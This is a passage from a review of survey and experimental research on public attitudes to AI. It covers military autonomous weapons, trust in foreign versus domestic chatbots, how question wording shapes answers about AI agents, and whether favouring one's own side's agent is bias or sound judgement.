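Horowitz replied that he had not claimed to measure the public conscience, only to show that opinion depends on context. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, and politicians and campaigners will have supplied plenty of context by the time a government decides whether to use them. He also pointed out that a plain question does not separate opposition to autonomous weapons from opposition to all weapons. He had left out malfunctions because Carpenter had already found that most people were opposed, so it was more informative to test whether good news could change their minds. In a longer version of the reply, *Building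 social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, he noted that the Martens Clause does not limit the public conscience to moral beliefs.

Carpenter seems to be right about the clause, since people can hold a moral objection and still drop it under pressure. But Horowitz's experiment is the better guide to what a public would tolerate in a war. The next section discusses how much the wording of a question changes answers about AI in general.

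Carpenter's survey also let people explain their answers in their own words. The vast majority of supporters wanted to protect their own country's forces, and hardly any hoped to spare civilians. Opponents mostly gave moral reasons, though some feared machines running out of control. A supporter who values autonomous weapons for keeping American soldiers safe has no such reason to accept them in an enemy's army, while an opponent who thinks machines should never kill has the same objection to both armies. The own-side gap may therefore be concentrated among supporters, but neither Carpenter nor Horowitz asked about foreign weapons.

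### When other countries build them first

Pollsters have twice asked Americans whether their answer would change if other countries were already developing AI weapons. Brookings, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), it reached 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. (Despite the headline, the published figures are about other countries in general.)

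| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings: develop AI for warfare | 30% | 39% |
| Brookings: the same, if adversaries already are | 45% | 25% |
| Gallup: the US should develop autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Gallup: the same, if other nations do so first | 53% | 32% |

Support rose by 15 points in the Brookings poll and by 14 in the Gallup poll, although the polls were nearly seven years apart and asked about somewhat different things. The share of Gallup's respondents strongly in favour rose from 12% to 25%.

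The people who changed their answer wanted the United States to go without these weapons as long as other countries did too, which simple favouritism towards their own side doesn't explain. Someone who trusted only the American military with the weapons would presumably want it to have them whether or not other countries did. The preferences of those who switched resemble those in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates. If hardly anyone switched in the opposite direction, about 14% of Gallup's respondents had these preferences, while 39% wanted the weapons in either case and 32% in neither.

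The Brookings figures may exaggerate the change. Everyone answered both questions in a row, and the second differed only by a clause about adversaries, which may have suggested to people that adversaries should matter. The first question also left open who would develop AI for warfare, while the mention of adversaries in the second implied that it was the United States. Some of the increase could therefore come from people realising that the question was about their own country. Gallup's question was about American weapons from the start, and support still rose by 14 points.

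*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,500 Americans that gave people information about which countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Support for the weapons rose when people learned that rivals were developing them, but also when they learned that allies were. The researchers conclude that concern for security can override opposition to such weapons. That doesn't fully explain the result for allies, because British or French weapons are not much of a threat to Americans. Learning that allies are developing the weapons may instead make the technology seem normal or inevitable, or make people feel that their country is falling behind.

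Hearing about competition did not change people's support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. That fits the stag hunt too, since people can want their country to have a weapon if others do and still prefer that nobody had it. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% favoured working towards an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it.

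Many Americans also want limits on their own military whatever other countries do. In a poll for ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. In a March 2026 poll of 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), about three quarters backed limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. At the time, the Pentagon had barred the use of Anthropic's model because the company would not allow it to be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, so the limits were on the respondents' own side.

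### Why would people who fear AI want the military to have it?

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, for which Ipsos asked 9,000 people in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample included 1,000 people each from China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The mildest uses were analysing satellite images for enemy supply routes and recommending safe evacuation routes. The most extreme was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

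That last use was the least accepted everywhere, but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. These results look much more favourable than the Ipsos polls for campaigners, in which most people were opposed. The questions differ in several ways, including whose weapon people had in mind. "Enemy units" and a "defence system" prompt respondents to imagine their own army protecting them, whereas the campaigners' question was about weapons that anyone might use.

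Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who expected more benefits from AI in general were much more supportive of the six uses. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point on the benefits scale went with 0.45 points more support. People who were more accepting of military force were also more supportive (0.17). The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole, though people who held it more strongly gave lower ratings to the fully autonomous lethal system.

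The researchers had predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of military AI. Instead, among people with otherwise similar attitudes, support was slightly higher, by 0.10 points for each point on the risk scale. The link was no weaker for the fully autonomous lethal system, so people who worried more about losing control to AI were also, other things being equal, more willing to let it kill without human control.

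Rivalry would explain this. People who think AI is dangerous probably also think it is powerful, and if they expect hostile countries to use it, they may want their own army to have it too. Scholars of international relations call this kind of situation a security dilemma, because each side arms itself out of fear and so gives the other side more to fear. Some fear of this kind exists in the United States, where 87% of Gallup's respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the country with AI within 20 years.

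But Jungherr and colleagues did not ask people what they thought rival countries were doing. Their risk questions were about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's survival. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people who see AI as important may both rate its risks highly and find more uses for it appropriate. Some respondents may also give high ratings on any scale, which would make several of these attitudes appear related.

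Other results from the same survey give the rivalry explanation mixed support. People in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI, which fits that explanation, but the differences were tiny, at about 0.05 points of support for each point of trust. Trust in China made no detectable difference anywhere, not even in Taiwan. People with more confidence in international rules and institutions were more supportive of military AI, although they should feel less need for it if support comes from seeing the world as dangerous. The researchers had predicted the opposite of this result too.

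### Does it matter who the enemy is?

Critics suspected that American experiments overstated support for autonomous weapons by using terrorists as the target. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what participants read about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

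Information about the risk affected support in much the same way in all four countries, though Chinese participants were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was an aggressive state or a terrorist group had no significant effect. This is some evidence against the idea that people accept autonomous weapons mainly to keep up with rival states, since an aggressive state is more likely than a terrorist group to have such weapons. The evidence isn't strong, because both opponents were threatening and the experiment did not vary whether the enemy was armed with AI.

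In an earlier experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the same group asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. Most people's first preference was human control, but support for the autonomous drone rose sharply when it was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target. Telling people that a commander would take responsibility for civilian deaths made no detectable difference.

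So people's aversion to autonomous weapons, like their aversion to other machines, depends partly on how well the weapons work. But nobody in these experiments judged a more accurate enemy drone. A civilian would still have reason to prefer it to a less accurate one, while a soldier might not.

### The same weapon in enemy hands

None of the experiments above asked people to judge the same weapon both when used by their own army and when used by an enemy's. A 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises, came closest. In that poll, 71% of respondents preferred that their own country use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones when waging war, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons than by autonomous ones.

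The preference for human control was 11 points weaker when respondents imagined being attacked. It should have been stronger if they were especially afraid of the enemy's machines. They may have cared more about human responsibility when the killing would be done in their name, or thought it makes little difference what kind of drone kills them. Respondents had to choose between two kinds of weapon, so the poll doesn't show how acceptable they found either. People may still accept autonomous weapons more readily on their own side than on the enemy's, but the result suggests that this gap may be no wider than it is for weapons with a human operator.

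ITIF's poll allows a rougher comparison. It found 54% of Americans very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement, and 53% very concerned about other nations using military AI against the United States. Among Republicans, 49% were very concerned about the weapons and 55% about other nations, while among Democrats 63% were very concerned about the weapons and 55% about other nations. Republicans seem to worry more about who has the technology than about what it does, and Democrats the reverse. Americans were about as worried about their own government as about foreign ones, with 53% very concerned that it would use AI for mass surveillance of citizens.

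### Chatbots from a rival country

Researchers have tested reactions to American and Chinese AI more directly with chatbots, where they can change the stated nationality and keep everything else the same. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated a chatbot in April 2026. Half read that it was DiscoveryAI, developed by an American company, and half read that it was ZhengheAI, developed by a Chinese company. Both groups were talking to the same OpenAI model, which argued against the views they had stated on government surveillance or the effects of social media.

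Before the conversation, people trusted the Chinese chatbot less than the other one to be honest and to care about its users (d = 0.26), but just as much to be competent. Afterwards, they rated the two about equally objective. Participants moved an average of 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The two chatbots were about equally persuasive, and further tests ruled out more than a small difference between them.

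This is surprising because in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT became less persuasive once people read that it leaned towards the other party. But knowing that a chatbot is Chinese doesn't tell people which side it will take in a debate about social media, and a general notice that AI may be biased had no detectable effect in the earlier experiment either. A debate about Taiwan would be a harder test, because people would expect a Chinese company to have an interest in the answer. Liu and colleagues also had no human debaters, so their study can't show whether people would distrust a Chinese person more or less than a Chinese chatbot.

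*Do language models favor their home countries?* describes an audit of four leading models, in which the Chinese model DeepSeek favoured China but also gave some Western leaders high ratings.

In China, by contrast, users surveyed trusted DeepSeek more than ChatGPT. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in early 2025 who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, and asked them to rate the two chatbots from 1 to 5. For emotional trust, such as being willing to share feelings and ideas with the chatbot, DeepSeek averaged 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18 (d = 0.38). The gap was much smaller for trust in the chatbots' competence (d = 0.13).

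DeepSeek and ChatGPT are real products, so the gap may have little to do with nationality. DeepSeek may handle Chinese better, and people in mainland China often need special software to reach ChatGPT, which is a practical reason to be careful about what they share with it. Still, in both the Chinese and American results, people doubted a foreign chatbot's goodwill more than its ability. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a similar result from a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but that did not make China the more trusted of the two.

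In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2026), Xiaojun Li ran parallel surveys in the United States and China on whom people trusted to govern AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least.

Trust in a domestic chatbot may depend on trust in the government. Huang and colleagues found that among Chinese users who trusted their government's handling of AI, DeepSeek led ChatGPT in emotional trust by 0.43 points. Among those who had little trust in it, the lead was only 0.09 points, and the two chatbots scored about the same on competence. Both groups were Chinese, but the second seems to have been less sure that an AI under their government's control would be on their side.

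## How far do answers about AI depend on the wording of the question?

Answers about AI depend heavily on the wording of the question, if "wording" covers every detail in it. In 2026 polls, the share of people who seem happy for an AI agent to buy things for them ranges from 7% to 74%, mostly because the pollsters described different agents with different powers. In the best experiment that changed only the words and not the facts, people's views of AI barely changed.

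### Where survey answers come from

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have drifted further over four years than over two, but they didn't. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the results fitted a model in which a minority held firm views and everyone else answered at random. Converse concluded that many people have no opinion on such matters and make one up for the interviewer. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions.

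In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argues that people hold many considerations that pull in different directions, and answer survey questions from the ones that come to mind at that moment. Suppose someone has five reasons to welcome AI agents and five to fear them, and answers from whichever comes up first. If the wording makes each welcoming reason twice as likely to come up as each fearful one, the chance of a favourable answer is 10/15, or 67%. If it helps the fearful reasons by the same amount, the chance is 33%, so the wording alone would halve support among people like this.

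The wording of a question can have a large effect on the answers. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of one group of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them.

According to Zaller's theory, the phrase "an agent that acts for you" might make people think of cheap flights and an empty inbox, while "AI agents used by companies" might make them think of layoffs and customer service lines with no humans. None of the polls below tested this by randomly assigning people to one phrase or the other.

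### Three polls on personal agents

Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, surveyed 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026 and found that 26% would consider using a personal AI agent, 51% would not and 23% were unsure (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). SEON, a fraud prevention company, surveyed 2,026 American adults and found that 68% use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, though 50% were uncomfortable with one using their credit card details for a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries in January 2026 and found that 74% would sooner trust a personal AI agent than their best friend to buy something for them (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026, *Talk to my AI agent*).

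Nationality explains little of the difference between the first two polls. When Conjointly put the same questions to 1,385 Americans, 32% said they would consider a personal agent, only six points more than in Australia. About two thirds of the Americans in SEON's poll said they use an agent every week, roughly twice the share in Conjointly's who would consider using one, so the two polls can't have been measuring the same thing. SEON's respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of polling results from August 2026, reports that 24% of Americans use AI tools of any kind "often", which makes it hard to believe that two thirds have software acting for them every week.

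The "unsure" option also affects the results. Excluding the 23% of Australians who chose it raises the share who would consider an agent from 26% to 34%.

Accenture's figure compares an AI agent with a best friend, so someone who wouldn't trust either with a credit card can still prefer the agent. The comparison is also limited to purchases, a condition that is easy to lose. Hale (2026) omits it from a headline in *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*, writing that 74% "trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend", which sounds as if people would tell it their secrets.

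The three polls therefore don't necessarily conflict. The same person could ask ChatGPT for recipes every week, refuse to consider a "personal AI agent", and think AI would pick a better vacuum cleaner than their best friend would.

The effect of wording would be easier to judge with the exact questions, but Laguilles and Bacudo paraphrase them, and Accenture's report leaves out the one behind its headline figure. Paraphrasing can itself change the meaning. Laguilles describes one Conjointly result both as half of Australians not letting an agent do any of ten tasks without checking first and as half trusting it with none of them. These descriptions differ, because someone who wants to approve a flight before the agent books it may still trust the agent to find one.

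### One task, seven answers

The polls are easier to compare on a single task, buying something, and two more polls cover it. Russell's *Survey* reports one by Riskified, which sells fraud prevention. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* covers online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada.

| What the agent would do | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make a purchase without approval | Conjointly (Australia) | 7% would allow it |
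| Buy on its own within set limits | Accenture | 9% would allow it |
| Choose a purchase for the person to approve | Accenture | 32% would allow it |
| Complete a purchase and pay autonomously | Forrester | About 75% uncomfortable |
| Make purchases on people's behalf | Riskified | 55% uncomfortable |
| Use card details for a purchase the person requested | SEON | 50% uncomfortable |
| Make a purchase, compared with a best friend | Accenture | 74% would trust the agent more |

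The agent's freedom to act seems to matter most. In Accenture's survey, 74% of respondents would have an agent carry out specific tasks on instruction, such as returning a pair of shoes. Only 32% would let it choose something for them to approve, and 9% would let it buy without asking. That 65-point drop among the same respondents is about four times the difference between "not allow" and "forbid" in Rugg's experiment. An agent that asks before it pays is different from one that doesn't, so the drop isn't a framing effect.

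The effect is milder in questions about credit. PYMNTS's *79% of Consumers Want AI Credit Agents to Explain Themselves* (2026) found that 63% of American consumers would let an agent compare credit offers and 49% would let it apply for credit.

Asking people whether they are comfortable with something can also produce very different numbers from asking whether they would permit it. Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, but people tolerate many services that make them uncomfortable.

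### What the sponsors sell

SEON (2026) markets itself as a "command center" for fraud prevention, and its chief executive pitched the company's software when presenting the poll. Riskified, which is in the same business, found that more than half of consumers think AI could increase online fraud. Accenture sells consulting and AI services to brands, and warns them in its report that almost no company is ready for AI agents. Conjointly has less at stake in the answer, because it benefits from attention whatever Australians think of agents. Its questions were part of Brand Tracker, a Conjointly product that Lee (2026) promotes in *Brand Tracker publishes first wave data from Australian markets*.

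The figures can still be accurate. The sponsors' interests probably influence what they ask and which result they put first more than they influence the figures themselves. Accenture could have led with the 9% who would let an agent shop unsupervised, and SEON with the half who did not report discomfort.

Organisations with no product to sell also find that people are wary. *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), from the non-profit consumer group Consumer Reports, found that between 56% and 74% of Americans were at least somewhat uncomfortable with each of five uses of agentic AI. But the survey opened with a note that it was about how financial companies, such as banks and insurers, may use AI. *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, from the trade publication PYMNTS, instead drew on a survey of 2,299 Americans about 54 personal uses.

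Zaller's theory predicts this pattern, with people feeling enthusiastic when they think about their own uses of AI and uncomfortable when they think about a bank's. The pattern is weak support for the theory, though, because finance also involves higher stakes than most shopping.

### Asking about the companies

Polls about the makers of AI are more negative than polls about using it. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (August 2026) reported that surveys in Europe and the United States found distrust of both the technology and the executives promoting it. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (October 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Yet YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons use AI every week.

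How bad AI companies look depends on what they are compared with. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. AI firms would presumably look worse if they were compared with a more popular industry.

Other questions mention a threat. In *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), YouGov asked about AI companies' ability to control their models and stop people from using them to hack confidential data. The words "if any" make it easier to answer "none". The question also combines two issues, so someone who thinks companies control their models well but can't stop determined criminals has no good way to answer.

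Ipsos supplied reasons in one question, and two thirds of workers said they expect AI to make work worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". In another Ipsos result, 62% of workers in 32 countries said AI had saved them time over the past year. The same worker could hold both views, liking the tool but worrying about what the boss will do with it.

These polls matter for the own-side gap because a personal agent usually runs on a company's model. The same software can be described as "your AI agent" or "an AI company's agent", and a survey question that uses only one description will measure only part of what people think about it.

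### Changing the words and keeping the facts

A change of wording has a framing effect if it would change answers even among respondents who already knew everything relevant about an agent, including who owns it, what it may do and who gains from it. If the wording changes people's answers only because they learn something from it, they are responding sensibly to new information.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. The researchers had Americans answer questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answer again. Some articles were about large language models and others about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content but different wording. In one version, readers were told that nobody fully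 understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The comparison of the two versions included 718 people who had passed a reading test. It used 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it is good for society. The results on 12 measures favoured the conclusion that humanlike language makes no difference, and the result on the other was unclear. Humanlike language could still have small effects, and years of reading about machines that think could have larger ones.

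Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and afterwards had a more negative view of its effect on society. The results were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. The readers also became less confident in safety testing, but that finding is less certain because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. There was no clear evidence that the articles made people more worried about losing control of AI.

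So the content of the articles mattered, but the style didn't seem to. The experiment also happened to test whether mentioning companies matters. The humanlike version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions. The other version described them as algorithms "that companies use to make predictions" and said companies also used them to influence what people buy. If mentioning companies were enough to make people think of threats, the second version should have made readers more negative, but it made no detectable difference on any of the 13 measures.

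Both versions named Amazon and Spotify, so readers already knew companies were involved, and the versions differed in other ways too. Still, this counts against the idea that a passing mention of companies is enough to turn people against an AI.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) points out that researchers have used at least seven terms for systems that make or support decisions, from "computer program" to "sophisticated statistical model", and that people may expect more of "artificial intelligence" than of an "automated system". In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, however, most such labels made little difference.

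Labels can also give people relevant information. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income. People thought the article was less accurate when a label attributed it to ChatGPT, but the label had limited other effects. Anyone who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes has a reason to be less sure of an article it wrote, so the difference isn't necessarily a framing effect, even though the text was the same.

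### Naming the principal changes the facts

Answers also depend on whom the agent works for. In interviews for *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people mostly liked the idea of an AI agent representing them in choosing an energy tariff, but some had doubts about agents from self-interested parties such as energy suppliers. A supplier's agent might steer users towards the supplier's own tariffs, so people who accept an independent agent but reject the supplier's are judging two different products.

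Most questions about AI agents don't make clear whom the agent acts for or who provides it, so respondents have to guess. FF News reports a poll by Aevi, a payments company, in which 51% of Americans said they would not feel comfortable with "anyone" using AI to manage their money for them. One respondent may have pictured a bank and another a relative. If a pollster names the bank, the answers may change simply because respondents no longer have to guess.

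Naming the provider can have an unexpected effect. Accenture found that consumers were more than twice as likely to trust an agent owned by a brand or retailer as one from an AI company, even though a shop has an interest in what its customers buy. The top reasons were that the shop already knew their preferences, had served them well and had a large selection. Accenture's clients include brands and retailers, which would welcome this finding. But the finding also makes sense if people know their supermarket and have barely heard of the AI company.

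Even the direction of the gap can depend on the question. For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur and Liang (2026) surveyed 200 American adults about AI agents with social skills, from chatbots to robots. People supported the existence of these agents for others far more than they wanted to use one themselves. That is the reverse of welcoming one's own agent and objecting to everyone else's. But supporting something for others may only mean not wanting to ban it, and other people's companion robots, unlike a rival's negotiating agent, take nothing from anyone.

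Conjointly's poll has a hint of the same reversal. Among 359 Australians who owned or worked at a business that people use in daily life, 34% would consider having the business join a personal AI agent as a provider, while 26% of all Australians would consider using such an agent. In the United States, the figures were 48% and 32%. Age seems to explain much of the Australian difference. Among people under 30, 42% would consider it for the business and 38% for themselves, and among those over 55 the figure was 12% for both. Owners and staff may also have been thinking more of new customers than of tough negotiators, so the results may not mean that people are happier to deal with other people's agents than to have their own.

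Few surveys seem to keep the task the same and change only whether the respondent, an employer, a company or the government uses the AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by researchers at two Swedish universities, asks the same people about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The order of the topics is random, which spreads out any effect of one on the next. But the task changes along with the user, so someone who accepts AI in an office and rejects it in a police force could be reacting to either the task or the user. The survey's introduction also mentions self-driving cars, medical data and manufacturing, which present AI more favorably than banks and insurers would.

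In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 Americans to consider agents for everyday tasks such as booking travel. The user stayed the same, and respondents separately judged whether the agent's provider would act in the user's interests. This helps show whom people think their own agent really serves, but the study leaves out agents that work for someone else.

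The questionnaire for *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring an own-side gap. It asks how far people trust AI representatives to represent individual people, then communities, then organisations, and changes nothing else in the wording. The questions still wouldn't measure the gap, because the respondent could belong to any of the communities and organisations, or to none of them. Someone might also trust an AI more to represent an organisation simply because organisations tend to write down what they want.

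## Is the difference a bias or a sound judgement?

Some of the difference is sound judgement. When two parties want different things, each has good reason to welcome its own agent and worry about the other's, and often more reason as the agents get better. But people also think less of the same proposal when it comes from an opponent, and they call an algorithm fairer when it decides in their favour. Nobody can yet say how much of the difference is sound judgement and how much is bias, because researchers have rarely tested the predictions on which the two explanations differ.

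### What a good agent costs the other side

Suppose an agent bargains for its principal against a rival. If it succeeds, the principal gains 10 and the rival loses 6. If it fails, perhaps by wrecking a deal that both of them wanted, each loses 2. With these invented numbers and a 60% chance of success, the expected results are:

principal: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 2) = 5.2

rival: −(0.6 × 6) − (0.4 × 2) = −4.4

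If the agent improves and succeeds 90% of the time, the principal can expect to gain 8.8 and the rival to lose 5.6. The difference between its value to the principal and its value to the rival, which is 16p for any chance of success p, has grown from 9.6 to 14.4. The two could agree on every fact about the agent, including how good it is, and still disagree about whether they want it in the negotiation.

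A better agent is worse for the rival here only because the rival loses more when the agent succeeds than when it fails. If the rival lost 8 instead of 2 when the agent failed, the rival's expected loss would fall from 6.8 to 6.2 as the agent improved. Civilians near an enemy drone's target are in roughly this position.

The gap also depends on how much the two parties' interests conflict. If the agent's success were worth 10 to each of them, they would value the agent equally. If it were worth 10 to the principal and 6 to the other party, both would want a better agent, but the principal would want it more.

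In ordinary trade, a stronger agent on the other side can both hurt and help you. In Anthropic's staff market, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. Part of that difference may reflect which items were sold, but it fits the finding that stronger agents got better prices at the other side's expense. Yet people represented by Opus agents also completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku agents, and a deal usually leaves both parties better off.

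Zhu and colleagues estimate that in the chip-trading game, players without an AI delegate earned 21.6% more because other players used one, though the figure may partly reflect which players didn't use one. The delegates made offers that were good for both sides, and anyone could accept them. Players would have been wrong to assume that they lost whatever another player's delegate gained.

People seem to consider interests when they decide whom to trust. According to *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, people who meet someone new first judge the person's warmth (whether they are a friend or foe) and then their competence (how capable they are of acting on their intentions). Warmth depends on how far the two people's goals match, and it affects trust in humans more than competence does. *Suspicious of AI?* describes research by McKee and colleagues in which people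 who thought an AI's interests matched its users' also tended to see it as warm and trustworthy.

A sensible judge would behave this way, but that doesn't rule out bias. People's perceptions can be wrong, and someone who dislikes a group may simply assume that its interests conflict with their own.

### The same proposal from the other side

During the Cold War, Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. When told the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% when told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% when told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

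Support for the plan was 46 points higher under Reagan's name than under Gorbachev's. Compared with naming neutral analysts as the source, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36. So most of the gap came from suspicion of the opponent rather than favour towards people's own president, although support was already 80% with the analysts' name, which left little room for it to rise. Few of the AI experiments include a neutral source, so their gaps usually can't be split this way.

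Psychologists call this effect reactive devaluation. Lee Ross wrote about it in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). Maoz, Ward and colleagues tested it with real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan less favourably when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel each thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side.

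Rating the same plan lower when an opponent proposes it can be sound judgement, because who proposes a plan can be evidence of what it would do. Suppose a voter thinks a complicated plan is equally likely to help or hurt, but also believes that the opponent is three times as likely to propose a harmful plan as a helpful one. On learning that the plan is the opponent's, the voter should lower the chance that it helps from 50% to 25%. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) makes this point in words, arguing that it is "not necessarily irrational" to think that what is good for the other side is bad for one's own. People are biased if they mark the plan down by more than their beliefs about the opponent justify, or if they still mark it down once they understand what it would do.

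Distrusting something because it comes from the other side is easier to justify for an AI agent than for a peace plan. Someone with enough time can read a whole plan and ignore who wrote it. But an agent will make decisions that nobody can read in advance, so it is useful to know whom it works for, even after studying it closely. The same distrust could therefore be a bias when judging a written plan but reasonable when judging an agent.

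Maoz and colleagues also found that nationality didn't fully determine which side people thought a plan was on. When a proposal was attributed to Israel's then-dovish government, Jewish "hawks" thought it was relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians, while Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks suspected their own government, apparently because they thought it wanted the wrong things. National loyalty can't easily explain this, though loyalty to a political camp would.

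Feelings about the other group matter as well. *Psychological Correlates of Support for Compromise* (Maoz and McCauley, 2005) reports a 2002 survey of 550 Israeli Jewish adults. People who thought that any improvement for the Palestinians had to come at Israel's expense were more opposed to compromise. People with more sympathy for Palestinians were more supportive, even after accounting for their views about conflicting interests. The survey can't show what caused what, but it suggests that a reaction to an opponent can involve both calculation and dislike.

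### Passing, failing and fairness

People also have a motive to find fault with decisions that go against them. When people weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, psychologists call it motivated reasoning.

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) looked for this among American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They told 579 workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who would get its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Everyone read how the algorithm worked and saw a table of its error rates. In one version of the table, the algorithm made the wrong decision about 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, and its error rates also differed widely by age and race. In the other version, the rates were almost equal across groups.

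The workers then entered their ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record, and received a randomly assigned result of pass or fail. Afterwards they answered six questions about the fairness and quality of the process, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

Workers who failed rated the process 1.04 points lower than those who passed (95% interval 0.82 to 1.26). Ratings fell by only 0.41 points (0.18 to 0.64) when the algorithm's error rates differed between groups, so a worker's own result had about two and a half times as large an effect. The effect of failing was about 0.7 standard deviations, several times the average aversion to machines in the meta-analyses.

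The difference could also be sound judgement, because a skilled worker who fails has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes, and 426 of the 579 had expected to pass. But the 153 who had expected to fail also gave higher ratings if they passed. If they had expected to fail because they thought they weren't good enough, passing should have made them doubt the algorithm.

Even that isn't conclusive, since some of these workers may have expected to fail because they thought the algorithm was biased against them. One woman over 54 wrote that her sex and age put her at a disadvantage. For someone like her, passing would be a reason to think better of the algorithm. Motivated reasoning is still the simpler explanation for so large an effect, but the experiment can't fully separate it from learning.

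The effect doesn't seem to be specific to algorithms either. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 209 people involved in court cases, in which those who got a favourable result thought the court officials had been fairer. Their own experiment had no human decision-maker for comparison. The algorithm worked for the same company whether a worker passed or failed, so the experiment shows how much a good or bad result affects people's judgement when the decision-maker's side stays the same.

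The unequal error rates lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm by about a point more when an outside company had built it than when the website's own computer scientists had. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers expected an outside company to care less about their interests. But workers don't seem to have distrusted outsiders in general, because when the error rates were nearly equal, those who passed rated the outside company's algorithm about 0.6 points higher than the in-house one.

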